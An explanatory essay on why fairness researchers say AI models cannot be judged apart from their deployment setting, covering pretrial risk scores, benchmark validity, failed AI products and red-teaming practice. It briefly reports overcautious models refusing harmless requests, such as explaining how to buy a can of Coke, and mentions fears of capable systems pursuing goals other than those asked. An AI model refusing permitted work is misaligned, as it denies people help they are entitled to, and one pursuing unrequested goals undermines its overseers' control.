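# Why AI ethics and fairness researchers say testing a model out of context misses its social impacts

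## Why the critics say a model cannot be judged apart from its setting

An AI model is a trained mathematical function that takes an input, such as a question or a defendant's criminal record, and returns an output, such as an answer or a risk score. Companies build products around models by adding an interface, instructions, filters and other software. Institutions then use those products for tasks such as answering a bank's customers or transcribing court hearings. Hundreds of products can use the same model, and a product can have quite different effects in two institutions.

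The distinction matters most for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which developers release for many uses they have not specified in advance. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, separate the provider of such a model (OpenAI, say) from the deployer (Klarna, whose customer assistant runs on OpenAI's models). They also separate harms in the model, in the system around it and in society at large. One of their examples is speech recognition software, which makes more mistakes with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Testing the software on recordings will reveal those mistakes. If a court uses it for official transcripts, the mistakes may also affect a judgment, but the test will not show this because the effect depends on who checks the transcript and what the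 judge does with it.

Before release, developers mostly test the model itself, using benchmarks and red-teaming. A benchmark is a fixed dataset with a metric for comparing models on a task. In red-teaming, people try to make a system misbehave to find its flaws. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) reports that at the start of 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were checking their models for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyber-attacks or biological weapons, and OpenAI published its results in documents called system cards. Some frameworks also listed field trials and long-term impact assessments, but most of the attention went to what the model could do. Context-free evaluation is testing of this kind, which examines a model's outputs without considering its users, the institution using it or its effects over time.

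The critics of context-free evaluation are computer scientists, lawyers and sociologists who work on AI ethics and on fairness, accountability and transparency. They are concerned with social impact, meaning effects on people, groups or institutions, such as discrimination, lost benefits or changed work. Most of their case appears in four papers. Andrew Selbst and four co-authors presented the first, which makes the general argument, in 2019 at FAT*, a conference now called FAccT. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues presented a critique of general benchmarks at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. Raji, Selbst and others presented a critique of systems that do not work at FAccT in 2022. Michael Feffer and colleagues examined red-teaming in a 2024 paper at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society.

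### The argument from fairness

Students of computer science learn early to treat a system as a black box, which they can describe completely by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them. Researchers on fair machine learning carried the habit over to fairness. They wrote down a measure of it, computed from a model's inputs and outputs, and trained models to satisfy the measure. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, belonged to that field and thought most of its papers excellent on their own terms. Their objection was to the method, and it has three steps:

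1. Fairness is a property of a whole social system, such as employment or criminal justice.
2. The model is one part of that system. People and rules turn its outputs into outcomes.
3. A guarantee about the model is therefore not a guarantee about the outcome.

The critics want researchers to assess fairness in the whole sociotechnical system, meaning the technology together with the people, organisations and rules through which it has its effects.

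Their main example is the pretrial risk score. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home, must post money first, or stays in jail. Many courts give the judge a tool's prediction of whether the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new offence. These tools can be very simple. The one Kentucky used from March 2011, reproduced in *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), assigned points based on twelve questions, such as seven points for a pending case and one for a prior felony conviction. Totals up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high, and the judge saw only the level. The tool produces only a score, but Selbst and colleagues hold that fairness depends on whether the court releases the defendant, sets bail or orders detention.

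A court can detain two groups at different rates even when its risk tool flags them at the same rate. Suppose the tool flags 300 of 1,000 defendants as high risk in each group, and the judge releases everyone it does not flag. The judge detains all 300 flagged defendants in the first group but releases a third of those in the second, detaining 200. Detention rates are then 30% and 20%, and no further test of the tool would reveal the difference. A judge's decisions can also cancel out a difference in the tool's flags. If the tool had flagged 300 defendants in the first group and 200 in the second, and the judge had released a third of those flagged in the first group only, both groups would have had a detention rate of 20%.

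"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" goes further than saying that a fair score doesn't guarantee a fair outcome. It calls it a category error to speak of a technology's fairness apart from its social context. That claim is too strong, since "the tool flagged both groups at the same rate" is a meaningful statement about the tool, and someone choosing between two tools would want to know it. The critics need only the weaker claim, which is enough to stop a developer from treating a fair score as proof of a fair outcome. It leaves open how much evidence a test of the model provides.

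### The five traps

Selbst and colleagues list five "abstraction traps", which are mistakes that come from describing a system without its social context.

The **framing trap** is the failure to model the entire system over which one wants to enforce a social criterion such as fairness. The invented judge is one example, and a real one comes from Kentucky, where the legislature began recommending bail without money for defendants at low or moderate risk in June 2011. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied how judges responded, and Albright's slides on the same research break the decisions down by race. If every judge had followed the recommendations, 91.5% of Black defendants and 94.8% of white defendants would have received bail without money, a gap of 3.3 percentage points. The actual figures were 36.7% and 46%, a gap of 9.3 points. Judges who saw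 more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. The raw gap also reflects differences between cases, so it doesn't measure bias by judges, but an auditor who looked only at the recommendations would have seen about a third of the actual gap.

An accurate tool may also fail to improve the decisions it informs. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, ran a randomised trial of the widely used Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. They randomised whether the judge saw the tool's recommendation in each of 1,891 cases. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 75.5% when the judge had. Seeing the recommendation changed decisions a little but did not make them more accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, conclude from the research as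 a whole that the tools predict better than chance but that their effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions have been "at most modest".

This is good evidence for step 3, but it should also ease some of the related fears. In Dane County, the rates of wrong decisions did not change significantly for any racial group or either gender. A judge who often ignores a tool will prevent some of its harm as well as some of its benefit.

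The **portability trap** is the failure to understand that a tool designed for one social context may mislead or do harm in another. Programmers value reusable code, and to a programmer, predicting a bad hire and predicting a missed court date look like the same problem, binary classification. But the consequences of error differ. When a résumé screen wrongly passes a candidate, the employer wastes an interview. When a risk score wrongly marks a defendant as dangerous, someone may sit in jail. "Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" adds that even two courts may differ too much for a tool to move between them. The Public Safety Assessment partly addresses this. It calculates risk scores from nine fixed factors, then uses a separate formula to turn them into a recommendation based on a jurisdiction's resources and tolerance for risk. The formula can reflect local policy, but it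 doesn't account for how local judges will respond.

The **formalism trap** is the failure to account for the full meaning of a concept like fairness, which can be procedural, contextual and open to dispute, and which mathematics cannot settle. The best-known dispute over a risk score, about a commercial tool called COMPAS, was of this kind. Journalists at ProPublica found that its error rates differed between racial groups, and its maker, Northpointe, answered that it was equally accurate across them. Both can be right, as a second invented example shows. Suppose 500 of 1,000 defendants in one group would miss court, and 200 of 1,000 in another. In each group, the tool flags 60% of those who would miss court, and 60% of the people it flags would miss court. It then flags 500 people in the first group, 200 of whom would have come to court, and 200 in the second, 80 of whom would have come.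 Among defendants who would have come to court, it wrongly flags 200 of 500 (40%) in the first group and 80 of 800 (10%) in the second. Flags are equally reliable in both groups, but such defendants are four times as likely to be flagged in the first, and mathematics cannot determine which kind of equality matters more.

Whether a decision is legal often depends on why and how it was made. An employer can legally fire someone for poor work but not for their race, although the outcome is the same. For a pretrial score, a fair procedure might let the defence lawyer contest the result before the judge. Metrics computed from the scores can't show whether the lawyer has that chance.

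The **ripple effect trap** is the failure to understand how putting a technology into an existing social system changes its behaviour and values. Judges might defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it as an intrusion. At sentencing, a dangerousness score might lead them to neglect aims that nobody has quantified, such as rehabilitation. Kentucky allows an unusually clean test of whether judges defer, because the risk formula stayed the same when the recommendations were introduced. Albright found that judges granted bail without money about 50% more often in low- and moderate-risk cases after the change. Part of that rise may have come from a new duty to consult the risk levels. After adjustment for this, the recommendation alone accounted for a 30–40% rise in cases near the cut-off. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation shifted some of the blame to the legislature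 if a released defendant went on to offend. Testing the formula's twelve questions in May and again in July would not have revealed this effect.

That ripple effect was in the direction the legislature wanted. There is little evidence so far that officials in the courts stop thinking and obey the machine, the effect that critics of automation most often warn about. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that officials often override the recommendations and show no sign of over-reliance, and in one study they reviewed, the recommendations' influence fell over time. They caution that the good studies cover only a few tools, nearly all in the United States.

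The last trap is the **solutionism trap**, the failure to recognise that the best solution to a problem may not involve technology. A team that begins with a risk score can improve it indefinitely without asking whether the court needs one. If the aim is to hold fewer people before trial, a state could release defendants charged with non-violent crimes by default. Selbst and colleagues want designers to compare their tool with that option as well as with rival tools. Unlike the other four traps, this one could remain even after a perfect evaluation of the tool together with the judge who uses it.

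### The remedy, and how far the argument reaches

"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" proposes widening the system under study to include at least one technical element and at least one social one, such as an institution or a human decision. It also suggests going through the traps in reverse, starting with whether to build anything at all, and running pilot studies to learn whether judges follow the scores. In the first invented example, including the judge's rate of release for each group reveals the 30% and 20%.

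It is hard to know which social element to add. A judge's decision to grant bail without money is different from the defendant's actual release. Albright estimates that the Kentucky law raised the share of low- and moderate-risk cases granted bail without money by about 15 percentage points. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for such defendants rose by only four points, from 63% to 67%, while full compliance would have raised it by 37 points. The two analyses use different methods, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, a study that included the judge's bail decision but nothing after it would have met the critics' minimum and could have badly overstated how many people went home.

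Every test leaves something out, as Selbst and colleagues grant. They write that modelling the entire network of people and things around a tool would remove the benefits of abstraction, and that designing for every social contingency is impossible. The complaint against context-free evaluation therefore has to be that the omitted part changes the answer, which will be true of some tools and some questions more than others. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi borrow a comparison with drug trials that seems about right. Checking a tool's predictions resembles an early safety trial, and studying judges who use it resembles the late trial that measures effects on patients. Drug developers still run the early trial, even though it cannot replace the late one.

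The argument is also about fairness, and its first step doesn't automatically hold for other properties. Whether a model can write a working program, for example, looks like a fact about the model. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a separate case for safety in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, which mostly concerns misuse. They observe that a phishing email is an ordinary email. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model never sees, so a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. They allow a few exceptions and think the argument applies "less strongly" to bias and accidents. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) replies that some safety measures do belong in the model and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. The argument extends more easily to social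 impacts than to safety, almost trivially, because an effect on people or institutions is by definition something a model doesn't have on its own. How well a test of the model can predict such effects is still in dispute.

General-purpose models make that question harder because they are portable by design, which in one way worsens the portability trap. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) says that before large language models, building a machine-learning system often took a detailed understanding of the field where it would be used. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) notes that a public body can now adopt a general-purpose system without specialised AI engineers. This can remove a step at which someone might have noticed a mismatch. Older branches of engineering have faced a milder version of the problem. One safety standard for cars lets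 engineers analyse a component without knowing the vehicle it will go into. McDermid and colleagues found this hard even for an electric motor, which has far fewer possible uses than a language model. The motor might drive one wheel or a whole axle, and covering every arrangement took more work than analysing one actual car.

The same portability could also weaken the trap. In 2019, "Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" dismissed the existing techniques for moving a model between settings because they represented a change of context only as a change in the statistics of the data. A deployer can now describe the setting, including local rules, to a general-purpose model in plain words. If the model then behaves well across many settings, its developer has some reason to expect it to behave well in the next one. But that expectation covers only the model's outputs, and a judge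 in the next county may still respond differently to identical advice.

A model's flaws may carry over to new uses along with its skills. In medicine, developers currently leave fairness to the people who use their models, and those users generally find consistent biases between groups of patients, according to *Foundational values for foundation models* (2026). Because these biases are so consistent, developers could look for them before release. But Raman and colleagues think researchers still understand too little about how a bias in a general-purpose model carries through to the products built on it, and they want providers to pay for research into this.

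## What a benchmark score shows about a model and about a product

A bank that chooses a model for its customer assistant by benchmark scores has to make two inferences. The first is that a high score shows an ability, such as understanding language. The second is that a model with this ability will make a product that works. Raji criticised the first inference in 2021 and the second in 2022, with different co-authors each time.

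### From a score to an ability

Construct validity is how well a test measures what its makers say it measures. The term comes from psychology, where researchers test for traits they cannot observe directly, such as personality. GSM8K, a widely used benchmark, has a dataset of school arithmetic problems written in words, and its metric is the share of answers that exactly match the correct ones. Its creators offered it as a way to probe reasoning, which also cannot be observed directly. A model with a high score can evidently solve problems of that sort, but showing that it can reason requires further evidence.

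*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) argues that no benchmark can measure an ability as general as "language understanding". Its title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world, but a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. The paper's two main cases are ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs for testing object recognition, and GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a set of English-language tasks.

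The tasks in GLUE and ImageNet did not come from a theory of what understanding or seeing involves. GLUE's creators informally surveyed their colleagues, received 30 proposals and cut them to eight or nine tasks, largely for practical reasons such as licensing and awkward formats. Of the eight tasks usually counted, four tested whether one sentence follows from another, and none tested what speakers mean beyond their literal words. ImageNet's labels came from WordNet, a database of English words that linguists had built for another purpose.

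The data was also culturally skewed in a way the scores did not show. About 45% of ImageNet's images came from the United States, and only about 1% each from China and India. Searching in Hindi instead of English would have produced quite different pictures of a wedding, or even of a spice. A model could therefore score well on "wedding" while recognising mainly one culture's weddings.

Raji and colleagues also worried about how competition for high scores affects research. In the 1960s, chess led AI researchers to focus on searching through possible moves and neglect other problems. Later, the Chinese company Baidu cheated on ImageNet to support its marketing. Branford and Kraft (2026) report in *The Benchmark Trap* that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said the company's Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

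Even a correctly measured score means little without a particular use in mind. Raji and colleagues quote the machine-learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff, who pointed out that 80% accuracy might be enough for a botanist classifying irises, while a person deciding which mushrooms to eat might need 99% or more. A leaderboard that averages the two results hides this difference in required accuracy.

Raji and colleagues recommended benchmarks for concrete tasks with a stated scope and context, rather than a bigger general benchmark, which would have the same problem. To study broader abilities, they suggested other methods, including systematically designed test questions, audits, analysis of errors by group, and removing parts of a system to see what each contributes. Most of these methods still involve examining only a model's outputs. They would describe the model more accurately, but none of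 them requires anyone to observe a bank or a court using it.

The museum comparison is also weaker than it seems, because a test does not have to contain everything it measures. Fifty words can give a good estimate of a child's vocabulary if they are a fair sample of the language. A finite benchmark could measure a general ability in the same way. The stronger objection is that an informal survey of colleagues does not produce a fair sample.

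In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues, including Raji, checked how far newer benchmarks had the same problems. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, and used keywords, a language model and manual screening to narrow them to 445 that introduced benchmarks for language models. Twenty-nine experts then recorded how each article defined, sampled and scored what its benchmark was meant to measure.

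Most of the articles (78.2%) gave a definition, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12% took all their questions from whatever data was easily available, and another 27% took some of their questions that way. This can bias a test in ways that are easy to miss. For example, examiners who ban calculators in a mathematics exam choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score does not show that a model can handle harder ones. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so some of the reported wins could be luck. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity.

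These figures describe what benchmark makers did and wrote down. A benchmark can measure something well even if its makers never argued that it does. It therefore doesn't follow from the missing evidence that many benchmarks are "largely useless", as Branford and Kraft infer from the review. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, although models have probably seen some of its questions in training. They are less comfortable treating it as a test of logical reasoning. Their review left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so it may not describe the tests in a developer's launch announcement.

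### Whether a common ability lies behind the scores

Different benchmarks mostly rank models in a similar order, which one might not expect if they were arbitrary collections of tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Even between benchmarks of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding, the median was 0.68. Psychologists noticed over a century ago that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and they described the pattern with a general factor. If models have a general ability of this kind, it matters much less that GLUE's tasks came from a survey, because almost any varied set of tasks would measure it.

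The best test of this reply so far is by Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for the main analysis, dropping those that barely separated the models or whose answer formats made the results unreliable. They grouped the benchmarks by what each claimed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal of harmful requests. If the labels are right, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models similarly, and a reasoning benchmark should agree less closely with a knowledge benchmark.

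Capability benchmarks passed the first of these checks but generally failed the second. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with one another. Desai and colleagues then tried to predict whether a model would answer individual questions correctly, using either one ability score for two benchmarks together or a separate score for each. When one benchmark was labeled reasoning and the other knowledge, separate scores hardly improved the predictions. The labels therefore do little to distinguish the benchmarks. But the benchmarks do have something in common, which counts against Raji and colleagues' conclusion that benchmarking offers no meaningful measure of general capabilities.

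Safety benchmarks did much worse. Two benchmarks meant to measure bias, or two meant to measure refusal, often ranked models in unrelated or even opposite orders. BBQ, a widely used bias test, includes a passage in which Maria and John often go to the gym together, followed by a question about who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that is bad at reasoning. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to the rankings from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks. According to Desai and colleagues, this accuracy score is often the only bias result that companies report for a new commercial model. A company could therefore appear to have reduced a model's bias when it had only improved the model's reasoning.

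Another test in the study has a model predict from race, gender, age and education whether someone earns more than $50,000, and penalises it for gaps between groups. A model that reflects real inequality more accurately may score worse. Desai and colleagues caution that bias may be several different things that need not occur together, in which case weak agreement between tests doesn't make any of them bad. But a good result on one bias test is little reason to expect a good result on another. The common-ability reply is weakest for the tests that bear most directly on discrimination, one of the critics' main concerns.

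A correlation between two measures also doesn't show what causes it. Among children aged four to fourteen, shoe size and vocabulary go up together because both increase with age. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor in benchmark scores is largely a stand-in for model size. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, reports that the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns adjusted for size.

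Zhu studied newer models and used their release dates instead of their sizes, which are mostly secret. Across 96 model configurations and twelve benchmarks, one factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared. Adjusting for release date lowered this to 59.6%, but the uncertainty was wide enough that the true drop could be zero. Part of the link between release date and scores also comes from newer models being better.

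Four of Zhu's benchmarks imitate professional work or tasks in which a model uses software tools over many steps. A simple average of scores on the other benchmarks predicted about 77% of the variation in these four, which is good evidence that scores help predict results on tests a model has not yet taken. But all the evidence comes from tests, and Zhu leaves open whether the scores predict performance on real professional tasks.

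Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives two possible explanations for why models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. A single ability might drive all the scores, or developers might improve each skill separately because customers want all of them. Epoch AI found slight evidence for the second explanation. After it removed the general factor, Anthropic's Claude models stood out as better at multi-step computer tasks and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, roughly in line with the company's priorities. If a single ability is responsible, a general-purpose model with good scores will probably cope with a job nobody has tested. That is less certain if developers have to improve each skill separately, because the job may need a skill they never worked on.

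### From an ability to a working product

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argued that companies, policymakers and even critics of AI tend to assume that a deployed product does the job people sell or use it for. Auditors of hiring software, for example, mostly check that it selects enough people from protected groups, a test that software choosing applicants at random could pass. They rarely ask whether the software can identify good employees.

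The paper opens with MIDAS, an algorithm that Michigan used to detect fraud in unemployment benefits. It falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases. One of the people accused, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. A test that checked only whether MIDAS accused different groups at equal rates would have missed the main problem, which was that so many of the accusations were false.

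Raji and colleagues studied how such systems fail, using a database of incidents and controversies compiled by journalists. From more than 800 cases, they selected 283, dated 2012 to 2021, in which the failure of a product said to use AI or data had caused the reported harm. They sorted the failures into four groups.

Some products attempt an impossible task. In 2020, researchers at Harrisburg University announced software that would infer "criminality" from a person's face. Critics replied that a face has no plausible connection with crime except through biased ideas of who counts as a criminal, so better engineering could not fix the software. Other products fail because of poor design, implementation or testing. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the software company Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Outside researchers found that its risk estimates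 were unreliable in other hospitals (an example of the portability trap) and that it discriminated against under-represented groups.

Deployment failures appear only once a product is in use. In one year, Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of their facial-recognition searches, which made false matches more likely. Communication failures, the last group, occur when sellers mislead buyers about what a product can do. Amazon promoted its facial-recognition service to police with confidence thresholds of 80% or 85%. When the American Civil Liberties Union tested the service on members of the US Congress at its default setting, it wrongly matched 28 of them to mugshots. Amazon replied that police should use a threshold of 95% or 99%, but it had given this advice in manuals that users did not read.

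The database can show how AI fails but not how often, because journalists record controversies and nobody counted the products that worked. This means 283 out of 800 is not a failure rate, and the paper's opening claim that deployed AI systems "often do not work" is less well supported than its account of how they fail.

The cases also only partly support the view that evaluators must study a product's social setting. Researchers could detect the problems with Epic's model by running it on another hospital's records, without watching a doctor use it. The American Civil Liberties Union's test required only photographs and the settings that customers received. The Las Vegas example depends most on what users did. Much of the evidence supports the simpler approach of testing the product as customers will receive it, on data from the places that will use it.

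Focusing on whether a system works also has a legal advantage. It can be hard to determine under existing law whether a system is unfair, but regulators and courts have long experience with products that do not work. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims about a product, and buyers may be able to rely on a warranty.

### How the claim stands in late 2026

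The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 240 complete paid projects, most of them from freelancers, in fields including architecture, game development and data analysis. Each project has a written brief, the files needed for the work, and a finished version by a professional. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, receive the same brief and files. Human evaluators then decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's.

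In October 2025, the best agent successfully completed 2.5% of the freelance projects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a model released in November 2026, reports a score of 41.3% for that model, while three other recent models in the same table scored between 17.9% and 21.3%. The table also shows that an academic test can be a poor predictor of gains in paid work. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, rose from 65.6% to 74.2%, while the share of freelance projects completed successfully more than doubled, from 17.9% to 41.3%.

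This is much closer to the concrete, well-scoped benchmark that Raji and colleagues asked for in 2021, but it still leaves out most of the setting. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required interaction with people, so an agent never has to ask a client what the brief means or respond to a complaint. They also excluded work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Only trials with human users could show how well a freelancer works with the same model.

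As in Wagstaff's mushroom example, how accurate a system needs to be depends on its use. A client can reject a bad logo, so an agent that succeeds 41.3% of the time may be worth using. If only 41.3% of a benefit agency's fraud accusations were correct, the agency would be accusing more innocent people than guilty ones.

The best model in Anthropic's table still fails on most of the freelance projects, so "often do not work" is still a fair description of AI doing such jobs alone. The phrase is quickly becoming outdated as a general judgement of what AI can do, since the top score rose more than sixteenfold in about thirteen months. But more capable models would not have prevented every failure in the 2022 paper. No model can detect criminality from a face, and a better model does not stop a company from exaggerating or the police from uploading a bad photograph, so buyers still need evidence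 that a particular product works for them.

Raji and colleagues' judgement on losing control of AI has held up less well. In 2022, they called this concern "extremely premature", arguing that AI must work at all before it can be dangerous by working too well. As of late 2026, that reason no longer holds. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as able to pursue loosely defined engineering work for days and to coordinate hundreds of other agents, sometimes more than a thousand. The company restricts some of the model's abilities in cybersecurity and biology because people could use them to cause widespread harm. None of this shows that humans will lose control, since a very capable system might still do what people ask.

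The 2022 argument had a weakness even when AI was less capable. It rested on the assumption that people who fear losing control of AI expect it to achieve its stated objectives, and that they see choosing the right objectives as the main difficulty. Many of them instead fear that developers will build a highly competent system that pursues something other than what they asked for. Such a system would not do the job people sell or use it for, so it would be a failure of functionality by the paper's own standard.

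## Red-teaming as evidence that a model is safe to release

A benchmark's questions are fixed, so it can reveal only the failures its makers thought to test for. Red-teamers can change their questions as they go and follow up on anything that looks wrong, which makes red-teaming a good way to find a model's flaws. Companies and governments have also used it as evidence that a model is safe enough to release, which is much harder to show.

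### Where red-teaming came from

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, trace red-teaming back hundreds of years, to warfare and religion. By the 1960s, the US military was using the term "red team" for people who modelled how the Soviet Union would behave, while a blue team represented the United States. Computer security experts later borrowed the term for exercises in which they work out how an adversary might attack a system, but they did not consider these exercises a general safety check. Wood and Duggan warned in 2000 that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that treating it as one could lead people to share less about possible weaknesses. In 2018, Bishop, Gates and Levitt argued that doing it well requires knowing how people use the system. The developer of a general-purpose model knows little about this before release.

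President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, mentioned red-teaming eight times. It instructed federal agencies to write red-teaming guidelines and required developers of the most powerful models to report their red-teaming results to the government. The order defined red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system" and counted discriminatory outputs and potential misuse among the flaws. Feffer and colleagues thought this definition was too vague for regulation because it left open which risks to test for, who should test and how to handle what they found.

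President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Red-teaming did not depend on the order, since companies had adopted the practice before Biden signed it.

### Six exercises

Feffer and colleagues searched for public reports of recent exercises and analysed six. Developers ran five of them: DeepMind on its language model Gopher, OpenAI on GPT-4, Microsoft on Bing Chat, and Anthropic on Claude 1 and Claude 2. The sixth took place at the hacker convention DEFCON, where visitors tested models from several companies.

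The goals of red-teaming ranged from investigating specific national security risks to finding anything "harmful". The testers were hand-picked experts, crowd workers, visitors to an event or, in some cases, language models. In two cases, experts with few limits on their time tested a model for six to seven months before its release. Crowd workers had about 30 to 50 minutes for each task, and visitors to live events completed only one task. Testers who were short of time kept returning to the kinds of harm that were easiest to produce, so they may never have examined the harder ones.

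Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful outputs, and only one led to a full published dataset, which contained 38,961 attacks. All six found problematic behaviour, but none led developers to withhold the model. Developers often described their fixes too vaguely for outsiders to tell whether they had worked.

The finding about release decisions is weaker evidence than it sounds. A company that shelved a model after red-teaming might never publish a report about it, so a search of public reports would tend to miss such cases. Releasing a model after fixing its flaws can also be reasonable. The incentives are more worrying. Feffer and colleagues observe that conflicts of interest may keep a company's own team from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while outsiders who might recommend it usually can't enforce it.

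Even a team with good incentives would find it hard to show that a model is safe. Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice in one of every 10,000 ordinary conversations. Someone who reads 1,000 random conversations has about a 90% chance of seeing none, yet a product with ten million daily conversations would give such advice about 1,000 times a day. Red-teamers are more likely to find the flaw if they focus on conversations that seem likely to go wrong, but their results then don't show how often it occurs in ordinary use. Tech Policy Press' *Beyond Red Teaming* suggests making it easier for people to donate their data to researchers, who could study how the public uses these systems, but for a new model that evidence would arrive only after release.

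### Which harms can a tester recognise?

Feffer and colleagues also surveyed 104 research papers and sorted them by the kind of risk they studied. People may disagree about the definition or seriousness of a dissentive risk, such as hate speech or an answer to a question about making a bomb. They agree on both for a consentive risk, such as private information, leaked training data, insecure code or phishing material. Feffer and colleagues say that evaluating a consentive risk requires no context and that a properly working model should never produce such content. They found 69 papers on dissentive risks, 19 on consentive risks, 14 on both and 2 on neither. They acknowledge that real risks lie on a spectrum.

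Dissentive risks are hard to judge from an output alone. The same list of ethnic slurs could help someone harass people or help a moderator build a filter. If developers assume the worst, their models refuse harmless requests. In one study that Feffer and colleagues cite, a model would not explain how to buy a can of Coke. Testers also have to rely on somebody's values. One benchmark in the survey measures agreement with Chinese values, while other tests may reflect those of the English-speaking world.

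Consentive risks are probably not as free of context as Feffer and colleagues say. Security teachers write insecure code for students to repair, and companies send their own staff fake phishing emails as training. A hospital's assistant should show a patient's medical record to her doctor but not to a stranger. Nearly everyone would agree about both the doctor and the stranger, yet the right answer depends on who is asking. The definition combines agreement about a harm with independence from context, and a harm can have the first property without the second. Some outputs, such as sexual images of real children, probably do have both.

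This weakens one of the paper's conclusions, that researchers have put "undue effort" into outputs that might be acceptable in some contexts. Feffer and colleagues themselves note that many researchers ask models about bombs because it is convenient. Developers have said their models should not answer, so an answer shows that a safeguard failed, whether or not anyone finds it dangerous. The count of 69 is therefore partly due to how easy these failures are to demonstrate. Disagreement about a harm is also a poor reason to test for it less. People disagree about what counts as hate speech, but hate speech matters a great deal to the groups it targets.

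### The charge of security theater

Feffer and colleagues argue that presenting the kind of red-teaming defined in public documents as a "panacea for every possible risk" verges on security theater, a measure that reassures people more than it protects them. They don't call red-teaming itself security theater, and they allow that companies may be using it effectively in private. They describe existing evaluations as necessary but perhaps insufficient.

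The evidence supports this narrow claim but not a much broader one. In all six exercises, red-teamers found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Finding flaws is useful as long as somebody fixes them. Red-teaming becomes theater when a company announces that it has red-teamed a model without explaining what the team found or what changed. Feffer and colleagues saw only public information, so they could show that outsiders often lacked this explanation, but not that the companies had failed to act.

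Red-teamers can also miss a harm because no single output looks wrong. One example in the paper is algorithmic monoculture, in which many institutions rely on the same model. If fifty employers screen applicants with one model, all fifty may reject someone it underrates, although each rejection might look defensible on its own. Feffer and colleagues therefore recommend audits and impact assessments alongside red-teaming.

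They also propose a bank of questions for red teams:

- **Before the exercise:** Which version of the model will the team test, and with which safeguards? What risk is it looking for, how much of that risk is acceptable, and what would count as success? Who is on the team, and what might they overlook?
- **During it:** How much time, computing power and access do the testers have, and does this match what a real adversary would have?
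- **Afterwards:** Who will see the results, what did the exercise cost, who is responsible for the fixes, and how will anyone check that they worked?

Companies might welcome such a list, since even firms with experience of red-teaming wanted more concrete guidance when the US standards agency NIST asked for comments on it. A bank considering a model for its customer assistant could use the answers to see whether anyone had tested for bad advice about loans. But the questions cover the adversary in more detail than the ordinary user and leave out the institution that will use the model, so a team could answer all of them and still have tested the model out of context.

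### Bringing in the public

Red teams can add context by recruiting testers who know it from experience. Data & Society's *Recommendations for Using Red Teaming for AI Accountability* (2023) criticises red-teaming for traditionally favouring people with advanced technical skills. A speaker of African American Vernacular English may notice mistakes in a transcript that a security expert would miss.

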